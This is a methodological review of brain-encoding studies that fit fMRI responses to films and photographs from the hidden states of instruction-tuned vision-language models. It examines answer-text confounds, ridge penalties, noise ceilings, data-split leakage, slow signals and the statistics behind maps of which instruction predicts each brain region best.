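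Another model, Qwen-2.5-VL, correctly identified the film. Asked about the place, it gave the title, the director and the year of release. Asked about the storyline, it recounted the rise of the stockbroker Jordan Belfort, none of which happens in the clip. LLaVA-NeXT-Video placed the scene in *Goodfellas*, then summarised the plot of *The Big Short*, in which a man called Burry foresees the financial crisis. VideoChat-R1 attributed the clip to *The Hangover*. Video-LLaVA named no film but described a conflict that isn't in the clip, in which a bartender refuses to serve a man, who makes a scene until he gets his drink.

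The short clips make such answers likely. According to the 2026 study, the clips in the film study lasted only 1.49 seconds. A clip that short cannot show a central conflict and its resolution, or how an early event influences later ones, so the model has to recall the film from its training, make something up, or describe what it sees. When asked how the characters' appearance changes, Qwen-2.5-VL described their clothes and noted that nothing changes within a single frame.

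A summary of the whole plot cannot predict changes in brain activity from one moment to the next, because it is the same in the fifth minute of the film as in the last. The people in the scanner, by contrast, learn more of the story as the film goes on. If the storyline instruction still scores well in some region, the useful information probably comes from the parts of the answers that describe the scene.

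One clip cannot show how common these problems are. A researcher could find out with little effort by publishing every answer with its length and counting how often the model names a film or gives the same answer to successive clips.

In the image study, Oota and colleagues compared InstructBLIP with its base model, BLIP-2, which has no instruction tuning. BLIP-2 often answered with "yes", "no" or the name of a colour, while InstructBLIP wrote detailed descriptions. They attribute InstructBLIP's higher scores mainly to its ability to describe and understand the elements of a scene rather than give only task-specific answers, an explanation close to saying that richer text predicts brain activity better.

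### How well a description predicts the brain

Descriptions of a picture predict activity in visual cortex even when no multimodal model or instruction is involved. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022) took captions that people had written for the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset and used a text encoder from Google to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. They then used RSA to compare the embeddings with the activity of small groups of voxels across the brain.

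The caption embeddings matched brain activity better than a list of the objects in each photograph did, across a wide network that included early visual areas. Because the participants' memory task did not require them to describe anything, Doerig and colleagues conclude that the brain turns what it sees into a semantic description by default. An instruction may therefore score well just because it leads the model to describe the scene.

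The visual system also contains information that captions lack. Doerig and colleagues trained a vision network to produce the caption embeddings from the photographs, and in many brain regions the network's final layer matched activity better than the embeddings did. The hidden states of a multimodal model may also carry information from the picture that never reaches the answer, so a researcher has to measure how much of the match with brain activity the answer text explains.

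Human judgements also support this. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compares people's judgements of how similar 100 photographs are with judgements of how similar sentences are. Both sets of judgements matched brain activity in largely the same mid- and high-level visual regions in people who had seen the photographs.

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the answer-text problem. They asked five vision-language models for a short factual description of each of 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They passed these descriptions and the human captions through five language models trained only on text, and used the embeddings to fit encoding models for brain regions that respond to faces, bodies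 and places. The best caption embeddings predicted these regions almost as well as features from vision networks.

The task was the same for all five models, but the scores differed. The human captions, which averaged 11 words, scored lowest. In the regions that respond to places, their estimated correlation with brain activity was 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the captions from the model Molmo, which averaged 37 words. In the regions that respond to bodies, the human captions reached 0.34, and the best machine captions, which averaged 28 words, reached 0.37. Changing the text can therefore raise the score by about a tenth even when the task stays the same.

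Length alone may not be the reason. The longer captions also contained more adjectives and more words for visible things, and captions from Phi-4 slightly outperformed the human ones despite being just as short. Bavaresco and colleagues link that advantage to more fluent writing. Among the language models, text embedders, which are trained to represent the meaning of whole passages, did better than models trained to predict the next word.

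### Controls for the answer and the prompt

One control is to pass the text of each of the model's answers through a separate text encoder that never receives the picture, then fit an encoding model to the embeddings. If the embeddings of the emotion answers predict responses better than those of the counting answers in the same voxels where the hidden states show this difference, the text is enough to explain the map. Variance partitioning then shows whether the hidden states explain any variance that the answer text does not.

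In the image study, Oota and colleagues gave human captions to LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only language model, which scored about as well as a purely visual network and below the instruction-tuned models. By contrast, the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, received the same captions and scored about as well as the instruction-tuned models. LLaMA's lower score is therefore weak evidence that text is not enough. Bavaresco and colleagues also later found that human captions were the weakest of the six kinds they compared, and that models trained to predict the next word were weaker encoders than text embedders. In addition, Oota and colleagues used the same captions for every instruction, so the captions could not reproduce differences between instructions.

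A stricter control keeps the answer fixed. The researcher feeds the model the same prepared description of the picture after the counting instruction and after the emotion instruction, instead of letting it write its own answers. The answer tokens are identical, so any difference between the two sets of hidden states must come from the instruction. Combined with the crossed set, this also separates the task from the wording of the instruction. However, the description does not answer either question, and the hidden states may partly reflect this mismatch.

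Matching the length of the answers is easier but less thorough. The researcher can ask for about 15 words every time or average over only the first few tokens. Asking for equal length is better, because long answers often open with a stock phrase such as "The video shows". Answers of equal length still differ in what they mention, so this control works best together with a text encoder.

Researchers can also avoid the answer by taking the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the picture and the instruction but has written nothing. In many models this token is a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so it is the same for every instruction. The hidden state may still contain some information about the answer, because the model uses it to choose its first word. The late layers in particular may already represent "three" or "angry", so the middle layers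 are probably safer.

The tokens that represent the picture are unsuitable in most models. If the picture comes before the instruction, their hidden states cannot depend on the instruction, because each token draws only on earlier ones. They are still useful for checking the extraction, since any difference between instructions indicates a mistake. InstructBLIP is an exception because it uses the instruction when it summarises the picture.

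The published controls mostly change the prompt:

- With no prompt, the model receives only the picture or clip. All three studies report lower scores in this condition, but removing the prompt removes the task and its wording together, and probably changes the text that the model writes.
- With a meaningless prompt, the model receives text that sets no task. In the film study, Oota and colleagues used a row of hash signs, and the early layers then gave the best predictions across the cortex. This shows that meaningful instructions matter, but not whether their task, topic or effect on the answer is responsible.
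- With an instruction but no picture, InstructBLIP scored below a version of itself with random weights. Oota and colleagues take this as evidence that visual input is crucial. However, a model that receives the same instruction and an empty image every time has no way of knowing which photograph the person saw, so its hidden states could not have predicted the differences between photographs.

A more informative prompt control would use a meaningful task unrelated to the picture, such as reciting the alphabet. The answer would be the same for every picture, so its hidden states could vary only through what the model retains of the picture. Their encoding score would measure how much of the brain's response the model can predict without describing the scene or working on a relevant task.

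Removing the picture is more informative when the model still receives some information about the stimulus. In the experiment with concept words, Bavaresco and colleagues removed the pictures but kept the words. They compared the models' representations with the brain activity of people who had seen both. The match fell sharply for LLaVA-NeXT but hardly changed for IDEFICS2, the successor to one of the models in the image study. A model that takes pictures as input can therefore match the brain activity of people looking at pictures largely through what it has learned about words.

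## Fitting the encoding model and computing its score

After extraction, the researcher has a table of hidden states for each instruction, with one row per clip, and a recording for each participant, with one row per scan. In the film study, each clip lasts as long as one scan, so the rows match one to one. The steps for computing a score from these data are standard in neuroscience, but some of them remove differences between instructions that a test of task structure would need.

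### Standardising and allowing for the slow blood response

The researcher first standardises every column of the hidden-state table and every voxel's signal by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts all features on the same scale. Otherwise the regression, which penalises large weights, would favour features with large values.

Studies differ in which data they use to compute the mean and standard deviation for standardising. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) computes the features' mean and standard deviation from the training data alone. Oota and colleagues standardise the training and test films separately, and *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the same procedure. Standardising them separately removes any average difference between the training and test films, which probably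 helps when the test film is a nature documentary and the training films are not.

The next step allows for the delay of the blood response. Because its timing varies between voxels, the researcher gives the regression several delayed copies of the hidden states. If *x*(*t*) is the hidden-state vector at scan *t*, five delays give the row

*X*(*t*) = [*x*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t* − 2), *x*(*t* − 3), *x*(*t* − 4), *x*(*t* − 5)]

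Each copy has its own weights, so the regression can fit the timing for each voxel. The five delays in the film study cover about 7.5 seconds. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses three copies, delayed by 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 seconds.

Delays multiply the number of weights. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in the image study, five copies require 20,480 weights per voxel, but the training films have only 11,017 time points.

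### Ridge regression and its penalty

Ordinary regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise the squared error between the recorded signal *y* and the prediction *Xw*. With more weights than time points, it can usually reproduce the training data exactly, noise included, and then predicts new data badly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

*ŵ* = the *w* that minimises ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *α*‖*w*‖²

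The first term is the sum of squared errors and the second is *α* times the sum of squared weights. A larger *α* shrinks the weights towards zero and spreads them over features that vary together. The researcher tests several values of *α* on a part of the training data held out for validation and uses the best one.

Both film studies try ridge penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, a narrow range for so many features. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* tries penalties up to 10¹⁶. Ridge regression multiplies the contribution of each direction in feature space by *λ* / (*λ* + *α*), where *α* is the penalty and *λ* is the sum of squares along that direction. With 20,480 standardised columns and 11,017 rows, the average *λ* is about 20,480, so even a penalty of 1,000 leaves 95 per cent of an average direction's contribution. Directions with little variation shrink much more,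 so the range may still be adequate. Reporting how often the best penalty was the largest one available would show whether it is.

A clearer weakness is that Oota and colleagues validate on a random tenth of the training time points. These points usually have neighbours in the other nine tenths, and neighbouring scans are similar, so a penalty that is too weak for a new film can look good in validation. This probably lowers the final score, perhaps by different amounts for different instructions. It does not inflate the score, because the test film is separate. Validating on one continuous stretch of film would avoid the problem.

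A single penalty also works badly when *X* combines very different sets of features, such as 20,480 columns of hidden states and one column with the number of words spoken. A penalty strong enough for the hidden states shrinks the weight of the single column too much. Banded ridge regression, which the survey credits to Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues (2019), gives each set *b* its own penalty:

*ŵ* = the weights that minimise ‖*y* − Σ *X*ᵦ*w*ᵦ‖² + Σ *α*ᵦ‖*w*ᵦ‖²

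The researcher can divide each feature set by the square root of its penalty and then run an ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Finding the penalties is harder. With 18 candidate values for each penalty, two feature sets give 324 combinations, but the 13 sets for the film instructions would give about 2 × 10¹⁶. A researcher who fits all 13 together can therefore try only a small sample of the combinations.

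Oota and colleagues say they use banded ridge regression because it shows which instruction contributes most to the explained variance. This works only if all the instructions are in one regression. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) points out that banded and ordinary ridge regression are the same for a single feature set. The maps in the film study compare one score per instruction, which suggests that each instruction was fitted separately. The 2026 study of longer clips is even less clear, because the main text names bootstrap ridge regression and the appendix names banded ridge regression.

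### Which differences between instructions can affect the score

Let *h*(*s*, *A*) be the hidden state for stimulus *s* under instruction *A*. It is always possible to write it as a sum of three parts:

*h*(*s*, *A*) = *c*(*s*) + *t*(*A*) + *m*(*A*, *s*)

Here *c*(*s*) is what the stimulus contributes under every instruction, *t*(*A*) is a constant that the instruction adds for every stimulus, and *m*(*A*, *s*) is how the instruction changes the response to particular stimuli. By definition, *m*(*A*, *s*) averages to zero over the stimuli for each instruction.

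Standardising starts by subtracting the mean over all stimuli. Within one instruction this mean is *c̄* + *t*(*A*), where *c̄* is the average of *c*(*s*), which leaves

*h*(*s*, *A*) − mean = [*c*(*s*) − *c̄*] + *m*(*A*, *s*)

The constant *t*(*A*) has disappeared. A small example with one feature and three clips shows the effect:

| Difference between instructions | Instruction | Values for the three clips | Mean | After centring |
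|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant only | Counting | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | −2, −1, 3 |
| Constant only | Emotion | 11, 12, 16 | 13 | −2, −1, 3 |
| Constant and clip-specific | Counting | 0, 2, 7 | 3 | −3, −1, 4 |
| Constant and clip-specific | Emotion | 12, 12, 15 | 13 | −1, −1, 2 |

The instructions in the first two rows produce very different hidden states, but the regression's inputs are the same for both, so their scores are identical in every voxel. A model could therefore have a strong internal signal for "count" and another for "judge emotion", arguably the simplest form of task structure, without any effect on a separately fitted encoding model.

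Leaving out the centring would not help, because the regression's intercept would absorb the constant and constants do not affect the correlation used as the score. In passive recordings, *t*(*A*) has nothing to predict because the viewer's task never changes. It becomes useful in recordings with several tasks, provided that the researcher standardises once across all tasks and fits them together. The constant can then predict changes in average activity between tasks.

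A separate fit also misses some differences that do vary with the stimulus. Suppose the model represents the same information about each clip under the emotion and counting instructions, but along different directions of the vector, so that the centred emotion states are a rotation *R* of the centred counting states. If the weights *w* are best for counting, the rotated weights *Rw* give the same predictions for emotion at the same penalty, so the scores are again equal. Dividing each column by its own standard deviation makes the equality approximate. Oota and colleagues describe their results as consistent with "task-conditioned subspaces", meaning that each task has its own set of directions. Separate fits cannot easily confirm this, because moving the same information into another subspace hardly changes the score.

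Apart from noise, a difference in score between two instructions must come from *m*(*A*, *s*). But *m*(*A*, *s*) also includes surface content. For example, the answer changes from clip to clip, from "angry" to "calm" for the emotion question and from "two" to "five" for the counting question. The regression cannot separate these influences, but keeping the answer fixed or crossing tasks with wordings can.

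### From predictions to a normalised score

With the weights fixed, the researcher predicts the test film as *ŷ* = *Xŵ*, using the hidden states for that film. The encoding score is the correlation between prediction and recording:

*r* = Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)(*ŷ* − *m̂*) / √[Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)² × Σ(*ŷ* − *m̂*)²]

where *ȳ* is the mean of the recording and *m̂* the mean of the prediction. The correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, not whether the prediction has the right size. Its square gives the largest share of variance that the prediction could explain after rescaling. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6 per cent, and one of 0.03 to less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

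To estimate the noise ceiling for Movie10, Oota and colleagues predict each participant's activity from that of the other three. They do this with varying numbers of other participants and fit the curve

*v* = *v*₀(1 − e^(−*x*/*τ*₀))

Here *x* is the number of other participants, *v* is the resulting correlation, and *τ*₀ sets how quickly the curve levels off. The plateau *v*₀ estimates how well data from an unlimited number of other people would predict the voxel's response. The estimate for each voxel is the median across fits to 100 random resamples. With four participants, *x* can only be 1, 2 or 3, so the plateau is an extrapolation from very few points.

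The highest ceilings are about 0.4, which Oota and colleagues interpret as a sign of low noise and little variation between people. That interpretation seems generous, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16 per cent of the variance. The ceiling also covers only activity that people share, so the score of an encoding model fitted to one person can exceed it if the model predicts responses peculiar to that person.

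Both film studies compute normalised scores for every voxel with a ceiling of at least 0.05, but dividing by such a low ceiling gives unstable results:

| | Voxel with low ceiling | Voxel with high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Normalised score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change if the raw score is wrong by 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Normalised score if the ceiling is really 0.01 lower | 0.75 | 0.62 |

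An error of 0.01 is an underestimate. Even if all 2,013 time points of the test film were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.022, which is 0.45 on the normalised scale in the low-ceiling voxel. The true error is larger because successive scans are not independent.

Averaging over thousands of voxels reduces random error, but a plain average gives unreliable voxels as much weight as reliable ones. If the first voxel's raw score were 0.04 instead of 0.03, the average of the two normalised scores would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. Dividing the sum of the raw scores by the sum of the ceilings gives 0.62, a more sensible result for a change of 0.01 in one unreliable voxel. A higher threshold also reduces the influence of unreliable voxels, but it excludes some regions.

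Oota and colleagues also calculated a second ceiling, from the similarity between the two showings of *Life* to the same person. This changed the average scores of five video models:

| Model | Ceiling from other people | Ceiling from repeated showings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.746 | 0.689 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| InstructBLIPVideo | 0.669 | 0.645 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.666 | 0.639 |
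| Video-LLaVA | 0.650 | 0.652 |

Only Qwen-2.5-VL and InstructBLIPVideo keep their places when the ceiling changes, although the paper reports that the ranking is unchanged. Video-LLaVA moves from last to second, and Qwen's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.068 to 0.037. Differences of a few hundredths between models are thus no larger than the effect of choosing another ceiling.

The film study's cross-participant result is another reason for caution. When Oota and colleagues fitted encoding models to one participant and tested them on another, the normalised score in the late layers averaged 0.757, compared with 0.734 when they fitted and tested on the same person. Weights fitted to somebody else's brain would normally do worse. The two averages may cover different mixtures of people, since none of the nine pairs in the transfer test uses the study's second participant for training,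 and the ceilings may also differ between people. Raw correlations for each participant would help to explain the result.

The ceiling affects averages over a region and comparisons between regions, but not which instruction scores best in a given voxel, because the researcher divides all the scores for that voxel by the same ceiling.

### Testing the score against chance

A positive correlation can arise by chance, especially between two slowly changing signals. To estimate how often this happens, Oota and colleagues shuffle the prediction in blocks of ten consecutive scans, about 15 seconds each, so that it no longer lines up in time with the recording, and then recompute the correlation. They repeat this 5,000 times, and the *p*-value is approximately the proportion of shuffled correlations at least as high as the real one. They use blocks because shuffling single scans would make a smooth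 prediction jagged, and jagged signals seldom match a smooth recording by chance, so the test would be too lenient. Because they test many voxels, they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

This test shows that an instruction's hidden states predict a voxel better than chance, but two instructions can both pass it easily without differing from each other.

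### How shuffled splits inflate scores

The test data must be truly separate from the training data, which is easy to get wrong with time series. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, examined this problem in three datasets that an influential study by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) had used to compare 43 language models. In the Pereira dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner. In the Fedorenko dataset, people read single sentences while electrodes on the brain's surface recorded their brain activity. In the Blank dataset, people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner.

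Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign individual time points to training or testing at random. A sentence can then be in the test set while its neighbours in the passage are in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can succeed using only information about which sentences belong to the same passage.

To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contains no language. Each time point has its own column, and smoothing makes neighbouring time points within a passage similar, but creates no similarity between passages. With shuffled splits, these features predicted the Pereira recordings better than GPT2-XL, the language model that had scored highest in the 2021 study. They accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first of the two Pereira experiments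 and 62.7 per cent in the second. In the Blank recordings, they explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

Contiguous splits keep each passage, sentence or story entirely within either the training set or the test set. The artificial features must then score zero, because a test passage shares nothing with any training passage. GPT2-XL still predicted the Pereira recordings, but explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance.

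The kind of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. On the Pereira recordings, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. The layer profiles from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. An incorrect split can therefore both raise the scores and reverse the conclusions of a comparison, which is a serious problem for a method that compares layers and instructions.

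Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 44 models. With contiguous splits, they found no reliable relation between how well a contextual language model predicts the next word and how well it predicts these recordings. That relation had been the best-known result of the 2021 study.

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies with shuffled splits, most of which do not state how they divided the data. One, by Aw and colleagues, reported that instruction tuning makes text-only language models more similar to the brain, and the film study cites it as support for this. Another is an earlier study of language tasks by Oota and colleagues. Hadidi and colleagues recommend rechecking the reported link between instruction tuning, world knowledge and brain scores with contiguous splits.

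### Position, length and word rate

Even with a correct split, an encoding score may have a simple explanation. Feghhi and colleagues used contiguous splits to examine why GPT2-XL predicts brain activity fairly well even with random, untrained weights. Sentence length and position in the passage together accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variance that the untrained network explained in one Pereira experiment and 100 per cent in the other. Some researchers had instead concluded from the untrained network's performance that the architecture itself is brain-like.

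The untrained network represents position because each position in the text has its own vector, which makes sentences at the same position similar. It also represents sentence length. One operation in the first layer gives every token's hidden state a positive average, and Feghhi and colleagues added up the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences have larger sums. The instruction studies average over tokens instead, which removes this effect, although the length of the answer still affects how much the average varies.

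Length and position accounted for 39 and 61 per cent of the variance that the trained network explained in the two experiments. Adding word embeddings, which represent each word without its context, raised this to 81 and 90 per cent. Hadidi and colleagues found similar results in all three sets of recordings, using position, word rate (the number of words in a sentence or time interval) and, where they helped, word embeddings. These simple features accounted for over 85 per cent of what trained GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira recordings, over 80 per cent in the Fedorenko recordings and nearly all of it in the Blank recordings. Adding GPT2-XL to them significantly improved the prediction in only 3.4 per cent of voxels and 4.7 per cent of electrodes.

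Such features may carry some linguistic information. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity rises during a sentence, and this rise reflects how people build up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept that a position feature may predict the response for this reason. But the score cannot distinguish a model that represents the meaning from a position feature that only counts from one to eight.

### How far the criticism extends

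Samuel Nastase, who led the experiment on attention to animals and their behaviour, reviewed the 2025 preprint by Hadidi and colleagues, then entitled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. In *Open reviews* (2025), he agrees that shuffled splits undermine core results of earlier studies, but objects to generalising from three unusual datasets that have small samples and mostly artificial material. He notes that many other groups use contiguous splits or test on an entirely separate story. He adds that the relation between next-word prediction and brain scores also appeared in a study with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, and in recordings of people who each heard five hours of stories.

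Hadidi and colleagues are more cautious in the published version, limiting their conclusions to the three datasets. They found shuffled splits in only one of 28 language studies that used other recordings. However, *Training Compute-Optimal Vision Transformers for Brain Encoding* (2024) and *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) still use shuffled splits, training on a random 90 per cent of the samples and testing on the rest.

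Some correlations also survive stricter checks. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) confirmed the similarity between language models and fMRI responses after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity, so it is more than an effect of high-dimensional data. The correlations were specific to models trained on human language, which a purely statistical artefact would not explain. But they also depended a good deal on the models having information about word position, most strongly in decoder-only models, which process text from left to right, as most current chatbots do.

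The instruction studies on still images and films avoid the main objection, because the image study tests on photographs that are absent from the training set and both film studies test on a separate film. The objection about simple features still applies to the film studies, because their encoding models contain only the hidden states. Nastase describes the usual remedy, which is to give word rate, speech sounds and periods of silence their own band in a banded ridge regression. For films, that band should also include loudness, cuts and movement. The researcher can then measure how much the hidden states add beyond these features.

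These simple features belong mostly to *c*(*s*), because the soundtrack is equally loud whichever question the model receives. They can therefore raise the scores of all instructions without producing a difference between them. They become a problem for the comparison when one instruction leads the model to mention them more than another does, for example when the model includes every change of shot in a detailed description.

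### Slow signals and 24-second windows

The overlapping clips in the 2026 film study create a further risk. Oota and colleagues used windows of 3 to 24 seconds, each starting 1.49 seconds after the previous one. Successive windows therefore share half of their material at 3 seconds and 94 per cent at 24 seconds. The hidden states for long windows must change slowly, almost regardless of how the model processes the film.

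Much of the brain's activity during a film also changes slowly. Some of it follows the story, but some reflects drifts in attention or arousal, or the start of a recording. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work by Antonello and colleagues that found a signal related to position in the first 100 seconds of stories, and removed that period from the test data. A slow feature that captures such a pattern in the training films can also predict it in a new film, so testing on a separate film doesn't rule out this problem. Scores were considerably higher for 24-second windows than for 3-second windows, and slow signals could account for part of the gain.

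Slow signals also make chance correlations larger. The test film lasts about 3,000 seconds, so it contains only 125 non-overlapping 24-second windows. If the brain signal were equally slow, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.09, four times the figure for independent scans. The permutation test shuffles blocks of 15 seconds, which are shorter than the window, so it breaks up the slow changes and underestimates how large chance correlations can be. Blocks of a minute or more would be safer. Nastase mentions another option, shifting the whole series by a random amount and moving the end round to the beginning, which preserves almost all of its smoothness.

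Oota and colleagues have a partial control for the slow-signal explanation. They ran two video-only models on the same overlapping windows, and the scores rose only from 0.58 to 0.621. If any slowly changing feature were enough, these models should have gained much more. The control is partial because the video-only models produce no text and may not represent the slow aspects of a film, such as its setting or who is present, in a form a linear regression can use.

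A better baseline would take the same multimodal model's hidden states for the 3-second windows and average them over the preceding 24 seconds. These averages cover the same stretch of film as one long window and change about as slowly, but the model never processes more than three seconds at once. If they score as high as the hidden states for 24-second windows, smoothing is enough to explain the gain. If the long windows still score higher, the model has probably combined events across the window in a way that improves the prediction. A separate band with the time since the start of the recording, loudness and speech rate, smoothed over the same 24 seconds, would show how much of the remaining score depends on the content of the film.

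The same check is worth running for each instruction, because some instructions may produce smoother hidden states than others. A summary of the last 24 seconds changes little when the window moves by 1.49 seconds, but the answer to whether one event has just ended and another begun can switch from "no" to "yes" and back within a few scans. Hidden states from the summary instruction might then fit a brain region with slow activity better simply because both change slowly, and a map of the best instruction for each region would make that region look specialised for narrative.

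## Comparing scores across instructions and before and after instruction tuning

Once every instruction has a score in every voxel, a researcher can compare instructions within one model or compare a tuned model with its base checkpoint. Oota and colleagues made both comparisons and take the results as evidence that instruction-tuned models form task-specific representations. Many of their scores are high, but most of the comparisons would look much the same if tuning had only made the models' answers longer and more relevant.

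### Results of the three studies

In the image study, Oota and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with the vision network ViT-H, CLIP's text encoder, and copies of the tuned models that had random weights. Averaged over the ten instructions, the tuned models scored significantly higher than ViT-H and the random copies and about as high as CLIP. Their normalised scores were about 0.8 in regions that respond to places and 0.6 in early visual areas. CLIP's text encoder receives no instruction, so a model can reach this level without instruction tuning.

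The film study tested six video models with 13 instructions and two audio models with five instructions. Oota and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned video models scored about 15 per cent higher than TVLT, a video and sound network that was not instruction-tuned, and about 20 per cent higher than networks that take only video or only sound. The revised version also reports a gain of about 9 per cent over base checkpoints, which they label "ICL".

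The two larger gains are weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the networks also differ in size, training data and depth. TVLT has 12 layers, while the tuned video models have 28 to 33. Since Oota and colleagues use each model's best layer, a deeper model has more chances of a good score. They acknowledge that architecture, training objectives and amount of data could affect their comparison of video with audio models, and these factors could affect this comparison too.

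The type of input also has a large effect on scores. The tuned audio models scored below untuned networks that receive video. Qwen-2.5-Omni scored 0.670 when Oota and colleagues gave it both picture and sound, 0.601 without sound, and 0.534 without the picture. Removing the sound lowered the score by about as much as the reported gain over the "ICL" models.

Prompts raised the scores too. Qwen-2.5-VL reached 0.746 with the task instructions and 0.639 without a prompt. In the study of longer clips, Oota and colleagues found that prompts added 0.069 to Qwen-2.5-Omni's score for 3-second windows and 0.226 for 18-second windows. These are averages over instructions, so they show that prompting raises the scores, but not that different instructions help in different brain regions.

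The control with the row of hash signs has a similar limitation, because any sensible request might produce the pattern seen with real instructions. With those instructions, the early layers no longer dominated, and the best layer got deeper going from sensory to language regions. A smaller version of Qwen-2.5-VL showed the same progression with lower scores.

The best-known figure from the study of longer clips is a rise from 0.67 to 0.943 as the window grows from 3 to 24 seconds. It seems to combine two ways of sampling frames from the film:

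| Window | Default sampling | One frame per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.667 | 0.636 |
| 6 seconds | 0.732 | 0.692 |
| 9 seconds | 0.785 | 0.752 |
| 12 seconds | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| 18 seconds | 0.894 | 0.957 |
| 24 seconds | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The 41 per cent rise reported in the text compares scores from two sampling methods: 0.67 matches the default sampling, and 0.943 matches one frame per second. Within a single method, the rise is 33 or 48 per cent. Both series fall slightly after 18 seconds, although Oota and colleagues call the increase monotonic. Longer windows still score clearly higher under either method.

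### Maps of the winning instruction

Maps that colour each voxel by its best-predicting instruction give the most direct evidence for differences between instructions. In the film study, the storyline instruction was the best predictor for 20.3 per cent of voxels in the angular gyrus, a parietal region, and 28.3 per cent in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. Oota and colleagues link both results to the regions' role in following a story.

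If all 13 instructions predicted equally well, noise would determine which one scored best in each voxel, and each would win 7.7 per cent of voxels on average. Oota and colleagues give no chance level, but 7.7 per cent would be too low for the storyline instruction, which stands out because it won the most voxels in these regions. Even if all the differences were noise, the top instruction of the 13 would win more than the average share.

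How far above depends on the number of independent draws. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so a region with thousands of voxels may contain only a few dozen patches that vary independently. The next table assumes patches of equal size, each with one randomly chosen winner:

| Independent patches in the region | Average share of the most successful instruction | Probability that some instruction reaches 28.3 per cent |
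|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 20 | 19 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 50 | 15 per cent | Below 0.1 per cent |

With 20 patches, the result in the angular gyrus is close to what noise alone would produce. The 28.3 per cent in the posterior cingulate cortex would be unusual for a single region, but the film study examined eight language regions. If the regions are independent, there is about a 28 per cent chance that noise alone would produce a result at least that high in one or more of them. With 50 patches, noise would be a poor explanation for the posterior cingulate result. The true number of patches depends on how smoothly the differences between instructions vary across the cortex, so it has to be estimated from the data.

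A permutation test can take this smoothness into account:

1. Standardise the 13 predictions for each voxel and divide the test film into blocks of about a minute.
2. Within each block, shuffle the instruction labels, using the same shuffle for every voxel.
3. Recompute the scores and winners, and record the largest share in each region.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and compare the real shares with the results.

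Using one shuffle for the whole brain keeps the spatial patterns intact, so smooth noise forms patches in the shuffled maps too. Recording the highest share across all regions corrects for the number of regions examined.

Even a result that passes this test may not show a regional preference. An instruction that leads to better answers can score highest across the whole cortex, so the researcher should subtract each instruction's average score over the cortex before looking for regional differences. Labelling a region by the instruction that scores highest in the most voxels can also mislead when some instructions are similar. If three instructions that ask for a description predict a region almost equally well, each may score highest in a fifth of its voxels, while a storyline instruction with a slightly lower average score does so in a quarter, and the region is labelled as a storyline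 region. Adding or removing a near-duplicate instruction could then change the region's apparent function.

Some published interpretations also depend more on an instruction's label than on its wording. For the visual regions, Oota and colleagues compared only three instructions, which raises the average share to 33.3 per cent. The instruction labelled "object and scene recognition" scored highest in 48.5 per cent of the parahippocampal place area. They consider this consistent with the region's role in processing scenes, but the instruction asks about the main objects and people and does not mention the scene. In the region that responds to faces, its share was 38.1 per cent, not far above the average.

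The results for the frontal lobe are inconsistent. According to the description of the map, the request for a detailed description scores highest in most voxels of the frontal language regions. But in the breakdown for the middle frontal gyrus, the emotion instruction has the largest share, and the request for a description is not among the larger shares listed. Oota and colleagues define this region as a single area of their brain atlas, so it probably contains few independent patches.

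The study of longer clips uses only four instructions, but it repeats the analysis with a second model, DATE. With Qwen-2.5-Omni, the request to summarise the clip scored highest in the most voxels in most frontal and temporal language regions. With DATE, the question about how the clip connects to the broader story did so in several of the same regions. If each region's function determined which instruction scored highest, the two models should agree more closely. Oota and colleagues emphasise the similarities, such as that both instructions scored well across the association cortex and that the question about event boundaries scored highest in few voxels. They also interpret the mixture of top-scoring instructions within larger areas as a sign of small groups of voxels with different task preferences, but noise would also produce such a mixture.

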